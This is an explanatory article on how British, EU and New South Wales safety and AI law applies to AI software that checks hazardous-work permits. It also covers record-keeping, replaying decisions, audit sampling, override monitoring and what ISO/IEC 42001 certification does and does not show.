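British health and safety law mostly sets objectives and leaves employers to decide how to meet them. HSE considers that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 therefore applies to AI as it does to any other technology. If a use of AI affects health and safety at work, the employer must assess the risks, including cyber security, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. For a permit checker, the assessment would have to cover what happens if it misses an out-of-date gas test, if it loses its connection to the list of open permits, or if someone tampers with it.

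"Reasonably practicable" means weighing a risk against the cost, time and trouble of reducing it. Under section 40 of the Act, a company on trial has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A company that kept no test results or records of decisions would find this hard to prove.

HSE's work plan for 2026/27 includes new guidance on how the law applies to AI, a commitment missing from its December 2025 statement. HSE does not appear to have published any general guidance by early October 2026. In June, it promised narrower guidance on robots that work alongside people, with the first stage due that summer (*Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry*, 2026). Andrew Curran, HSE's chief scientific adviser, said that the law is no barrier to adopting such robots but that companies fear breaking it. Buyers of permit checkers may well have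 the same fear, and guidance on robots will not help them much.

HSE also plans to consult on changing the regulations under which employers report injuries and dangerous occurrences. A company that uses software to decide which incidents are reportable will probably need to update the software's rules and retest them.

HSE inspectors can already search the database that Chambers and colleagues built to find out whether anyone has reported a particular industrial use of AI before. An entry shows only that a company has described the use, not that HSE has approved it.

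### What the employer and the supplier each owe

Under the 1974 Act, the employer has duties to its own staff (section 2) and to others its work may endanger, such as contractors (section 3). Buying a checker does not transfer either duty to the supplier.

Section 6 requires those who design, make, import or supply an article for use at work to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe. They must also test it and provide the information needed to use it safely. The Act defines such articles as plant and its components, and plant includes machinery and equipment. Software inside a gas detector would probably count as part of the detector. A permit checker that runs in a web browser fits the definition much less easily, so a buyer would be unwise to rely on section 6.

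Australian law has a similar gap. Mondaq's *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?*, a legal commentary, discusses how far a company may rely on an AI supplier's expertise, and reports that Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, wants responsibility defined more clearly. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a statement on liability for AI, according to a briefing by the law firm TLT (2026). Such statements can influence courts but do not bind them.

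A company can fill some of the gap by contract. It could require the supplier to disclose test results, give notice before changing the model, keep old versions available for a fixed time and cooperate with investigations. These terms would give the company the information it needs to meet its own duties, but the company would still have to act on that information.

The law could also push companies to use AI. Mondaq's commentary points out that as AI safety controls become common, failing to use them may breach the duty to do what is reasonably practicable. After a serious accident with a shuttle car in a coal mine, Queensland's regulator told mine executives to evaluate further engineering controls, particularly AI or infrared cameras. This argument is fairly strong for cameras that detect people near vehicles, but weak for permit checkers until somebody shows that they reduce unsafe permits.

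### Whether a permit checker is "high-risk" in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Software used for dangerous work does not automatically fall into this legal category. A permit checker could qualify as high-risk in three ways.

The first is as a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU law already regulates and that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A checker that displays warnings on an office computer is not part of any such product. If its approval also unlocked a valve on a pressure vessel, the supplier would have to consider seriously whether it falls into this category.

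A permit checker is more likely to count as high-risk under the Act's critical infrastructure category, which covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to an accompanying recital, such components directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, as a system that monitors water pressure does. A gas distributor's permit checker might well fit this description, particularly if the distributor relies on it to stop unsafe jobs. A refinery's checker probably would not, because refining is not on the list. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a gas distributor but not at a refinery, even though welding at the refinery is at least as dangerous.

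The worker-management category covers AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. Software that only checks the age of a gas test does neither. But software that chose welders by their safety records, or scored issuing authorities on how quickly they approved permits, would probably fall into this category.

Systems on the infrastructure and worker-management lists are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. A program that checks whether the form gives a time for the gas test might qualify. The case for exempting a model that recommends approval is much weaker, because the model is meant to influence the decision. A supplier that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons before selling the product.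 The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for the listed uses, including infrastructure and worker management, now begin on 2 December 2027, and duties for safety components of regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Separate duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output began in August 2026, according to TLT, but they have little bearing on whether a permit is safe.

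If a checker is high-risk, the Act divides the work between the provider, who develops it, and the deployer, who uses it:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build a system that records events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained, competent people with the authority to do so |
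| Information | Supply instructions, including known limits and accuracy | Follow the instructions and tell workers before using the system |
| Problems in use | Monitor performance and correct faults | Monitor the system, and report serious incidents and risks |

A deployer can also become a provider. For example, a gas distributor that builds its own permit checker from a general language model may take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and assessment before use. A company could overlook this if it starts with a few prompts and gradually comes to rely on the result.

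The Act specifically requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but an on-screen warning would do little to help an issuing authority who has only 3 minutes to check each permit.

People affected by some high-risk decisions have a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. However, this right does not cover critical infrastructure, the category most likely to include a permit checker. A welder at a gas distributor could not use it to find out why the software classified the job as safe.

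### New South Wales

New South Wales, in Australia, has passed a law with a much wider scope. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The definition would cover both a language model that assesses permits and a few lines of code that compare two times, so a company could not avoid the law by replacing the model with readable rules.

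Businesses will have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, says in *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that this clarifies that an existing duty also covers these systems. The duty would clearly cover a checker that wrongly approved the welding.

A new duty also covers work allocation. The version of the bill that went to the upper house required businesses to consider whether a system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in LSJ, the journal of the state's law society, predicts that compliance will depend partly on whether companies can explain how the allocation works in practice. A permit checker does not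 usually allocate work, but one that decides which crew starts first might be doing so.

Union officials with a right of entry will be able to require a company's help in inspecting a digital system if they suspect a breach of the safety law. They already have a right to inspect such systems, but inspecting an opaque model is of little use unless someone retrieves and explains its records. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* gives the notice period as 48 hours to 14 days, so a company would need to find the relevant records within days.

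The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines on these inspections started then. The other provisions can start no sooner than one month after SafeWork NSW publishes the guidelines. In mid-2026, SafeWork NSW still planned to hold a public consultation of four to six weeks.

Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* explains that the EU has a more explicit duty to evaluate the safety risks of automated decisions, but that it applies only to digital labour platforms. The EU duty would therefore cover a delivery app but not an ordinary chemical company.

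### What to record about one decision

None of these laws lists what to record about an AI-assisted permit, but ordinary permits are a reasonable starting point. OSHA's *Confined Space Pre-Entry Check List*, a sample form, has spaces for the issue and expiry times, the air readings and when they were taken, the tester's signature and the isolation of energy sources. When software affects the decision, the company also needs to know which facts the software used, where it got them and how it treated them.

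Suppose the welding crew finish the isolation at 13:00 and name someone to monitor the air. The other crew postpone their job, but nobody repeats the 06:00 gas test. A language model extracts the facts from the form, and a program applies the site's rules. The program finds no fault except the nearby tank, which it refers to the safety engineer. The issuing authority then signs the permit, and vapour catches fire at 14:20. A good record might contain:

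| Part of the record | Entry for the welding permit |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The form as submitted at 11:30 and again at 13:20, with every change and the name of whoever made it |
| Facts and their sources | Gas reading zero at 13:00, from the form because the link to the detector was down; isolation complete, from the lock register; no conflicting jobs, from the live list; tank at 8 metres, from the site plan |
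| Versions | The exact release of the model, its instructions and settings; hot-work rules, version 3 |
| Output | Referred because of the tank; no other fault found |
| Reasons | "Gas test will be one hour old at start. Limit is two hours." |
| Reviewers' changes | Safety engineer added a fire-resistant screen at 13:30; issuing authority changed nothing and signed at 13:40 |
| Overrides | None |
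| Outcome | Work started at 14:00; fire at 14:20; link to the investigation |

Investigators can now compare the facts the model extracted with the form, which gives the time of the gas test as 06:00. The form lists 13:00 only as the time a technician proved the isolation, so the model probably took the time from the wrong line. The two-hour limit was correct, and the program applied it correctly, but it used the wrong time for the gas test.

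The record also shows a second fault, this one in the program. The site's rules accept only the detector's own record as evidence of a gas test, so the program should have referred the permit when the link failed, but it used the form instead. The company can search for every other permit the system processed while the link was down and stop those jobs until someone has checked them. Without the entry for sources, investigators might have blamed only the model and left the fault in the program.

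The record should also include what the issuing authority saw, because the remedy depends on it. If the screen displayed only "gas test: 13:00, valid", the authority could not have noticed the problem without opening the form. If the screen displayed the form next to the extracted time, the company needs to ask why a busy person did not compare them.

The record cannot show whether the issuing authority visited the tank, or whether the person who took the gas test held the detector in the right place. The written reasons here accurately describe how the decision was made because a program produced both the reasons and the decision, but a language model's reasons might not.

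People should not be able to edit a record after the event, because someone may be tempted to make it look better after an accident. Corrections should appear as new entries, with a name and a time. The company also has to decide how long to keep its records. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs, and OSHA requires employers to keep cancelled confined-space permits for at least one year. In England, an injured worker normally has three years to bring a claim, so a company that deleted its records after six months could comply with the AI Act but have no records to show the court.

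### Why replaying a decision may fail

Investigators may want to run the permit through the software again to see whether it makes the same error. This is easy with coded rules if the company has kept the original facts and the version of the rules it used. The program will apply the two-hour limit to 13:00 the same way a year later.

The language model is much harder to replay. Many companies use a model on the supplier's servers, and the supplier may change or withdraw it. The model can change even if its name stays the same, as Simpson and colleagues found. If the investigators' replay now gives the correct time of 06:00, the supplier may have changed the model, or the original error may have been a rare result of random variation. The investigators cannot tell which from the current model's answer.

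The company can at least check whether the model has changed. It could keep 300 ordinary permits, along with the facts the model extracted from each, and run the permits through the model again before every replay. If a change affected 1% of permits, the chance that at least one of the 300 would reveal it is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Because results can vary at random, the company would first need to know how often the unchanged model gives different answers. Even if all 300 results matched, the model might have changed in a way that affects only badly scanned forms.

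A stronger solution is to run a downloadable model on the company's own computers and archive the whole installation. Investigators can then run the same model, though small numerical differences between computers may still change an occasional answer. The company must also maintain the installation and may have to use a less capable model. Alternatively, the contract could require the supplier to keep each version available for a year after replacing it, which would cover most investigations but not a claim brought after two years.

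Whatever the company chooses, it should save the facts the model extracts at the time of the decision. In the example, investigators can find the wrong gas-test time from that record without running the model again. They need to rerun it only to find out why it made the error and how often it would do so on similar forms.

### Sampling approvals as well as refusals

A complete record of decisions does not help if nobody examines the dangerous ones. Crews complain about refusals, so these get attention without an audit, but wrong approvals usually go unnoticed unless somebody is hurt.

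The checker at the imaginary site refuses 586 permits a year, of which 396 are safe. An auditor who re-examined 100 of these refusals would expect to find about 68 mistakes. Such an audit would help the company correct rules that are too strict, but it could not reveal a false approval.

False approvals are much harder to find. The checker passes 19,414 permits, of which 10 are unsafe. A random sample of 300 has about a 14% chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to re-examine about 5,000 permits, roughly a quarter of those passed.

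Sampling the dangerous work more heavily is more efficient. Suppose 2,000 of the approved permits are for vessel entry, welding near flammable material or jobs that overlap, and that these include 8 of the 10 unsafe permits. A sample of 300 from this high-risk group has about a 73% chance of including at least one unsafe permit. The company should still sample some of the other permits, because a form may describe a dangerous job as an ordinary one. If someone writes "repair bracket" and omits the welding, the permit will not be in the high-risk group.

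The auditor also has to recognise the fault. Reading the checker's summary first would make this harder, for the same reasons that AI drafts affect issuing authorities. The auditor should begin with the original form, the detector logs and the list of jobs open at the time.

### Comparing permits with the site

An auditor who only reads documents cannot tell when someone has signed for an inspection that never took place, as happened on Piper Alpha.

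Someone therefore has to visit jobs in progress and compare them with their permits. Four unannounced visits a week would cover about 200 jobs a year, or 1% of the imaginary site's permits. If the isolation or gas monitoring differed from the permit on 5% of jobs, the inspector would expect to find about 10 discrepancies a year. The company can also use each discrepancy to test the software, by checking whether it could have detected the difference from the information it had.

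Visits also miss things. An inspector who works only on weekdays will learn little about the night shift, and crews may warn each other by radio that an inspector is coming. Conditions on a job can also change after the visit.

### Overrides and resubmissions

The company should count how often people override the software, and for which rules. If most overrides concern one rule, the rule may be wrong. If they cluster at the end of a shift, time pressure is a more likely explanation. A low override rate is ambiguous, as it was with the radiologists who rejected fewer of their software's findings over time.

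Some people will get around a refusal without using the override button. Suppose crews resubmit 300 refused permits on the same day, changing only the time of the gas test on 40 of them. The detectors' logs show a new test for 25 of these. The other 15 need investigation, although some may have innocent causes, such as a detector failing to upload its data. A company that kept only the final version of each form would not know about these 15.

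Counting overrides by person is more delicate because it is a form of workplace monitoring. TLT reports that the British government's consultation on workplace monitoring technology, which closed on 30 September 2026, proposes principles including transparency, proportionality and human oversight. In the EU, software that used these counts to evaluate issuing authorities could become high-risk under the worker-management category. Counting by person could also reduce safety, because people may accept advice from the software that they know is wrong if managers hold overrides against them. A company could start by counting overrides by rule and by shift, and look at individuals only if it finds a serious pattern.

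### Test permits and retesting after changes

Auditors can learn more about false approvals by running permits with known faults through a copy of the system. Keeping the copy disconnected from live work prevents anyone from mistaking an invented permit for a real one. Unlike the tests of issuing authorities described earlier, this method measures only the software, but it can cover hundreds of permits in an hour.

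The company should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or the site changes the instructions, the rules, the form or a source of data. Safe Work Australia warns, in guidance reported in FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*, that changing an existing AI system may introduce or change safety risks. Even if the model stays the same, moving the isolation time next to the gas-test time on the form could cause the error in the welding example.

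Two versions of an AI permit checker can have the same overall score even if the new one misses dangerous faults that the old one caught. Suppose both catch 285 of 300 faulty permits. The new version might catch 12 permits with missing signatures that the old one missed, but miss 12 clashes between jobs that the old one caught. The company therefore needs to compare the results permit by permit. It also needs safe permits in the test set, because a version that refused every permit would catch all 300 faulty ones.

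Test permits contain only faults that somebody thought of. If the supplier sees them and adjusts the checker to pass them, a better score no longer shows that the checker handles new permits better. The company should keep some test permits secret and add new ones after every incident, near miss or discrepancy that an inspector finds.

### Independent review

Someone outside the daily operation should decide what to audit and should report the results to people who can stop the system. An auditor who works for the production manager or the supplier could be under pressure to report good news or say nothing. The managers on Piper Alpha took silence to mean that all was well.

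OSHA's confined-space rule requires employers to review their programme using the cancelled permits from the past year. They must review it sooner if they have reason to believe it may not protect workers, for example after a near miss, a hazard that the permit did not cover or complaints from employees. The same events are good triggers for reviewing an AI checker. The rule does not require the reviewer to be independent, so a company would have to add that requirement itself.

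An independent auditor may still lack the expertise to judge a decision. A software auditor may notice that a record omits the model's version but miss that two valves are inadequate isolation for a toxic gas. A process engineer may notice the valve problem but miss the missing version. For dangerous work, the company probably needs both, and they should talk to the crews, who may know about shortcuts that don't appear in any record.

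### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some suppliers offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence that their AI is trustworthy. The standard, published in 2023, covers the management system an organisation uses to control its AI. It requires the organisation to set policies and responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An annex lists controls on subjects such as testing, event logs and relations with suppliers. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

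Before awarding a certificate, an outside body examines the supplier's documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the supplier has procedures for managing AI and follows them, at least in the sample. This has some value because a supplier without such procedures is more likely to change a model without telling customers.

Certification of a supplier's management system is not evidence that its permit checker is accurate enough. The standard sets no maximum rate of false approvals, and the certification body does not test the product on a site's permits. A supplier could find that its checker misses 20% of unsafe permits and still hold a valid certificate, if it had followed its procedures for assessing and handling that result.

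A certificate may cover only one office or group of products, and a supplier's certificate does not cover the site that uses its software. A buyer should read the certificate's scope and the supplier's list of chosen controls, then ask for the records of the last change to the model, including test results by type of hazard and the date customers received notice.
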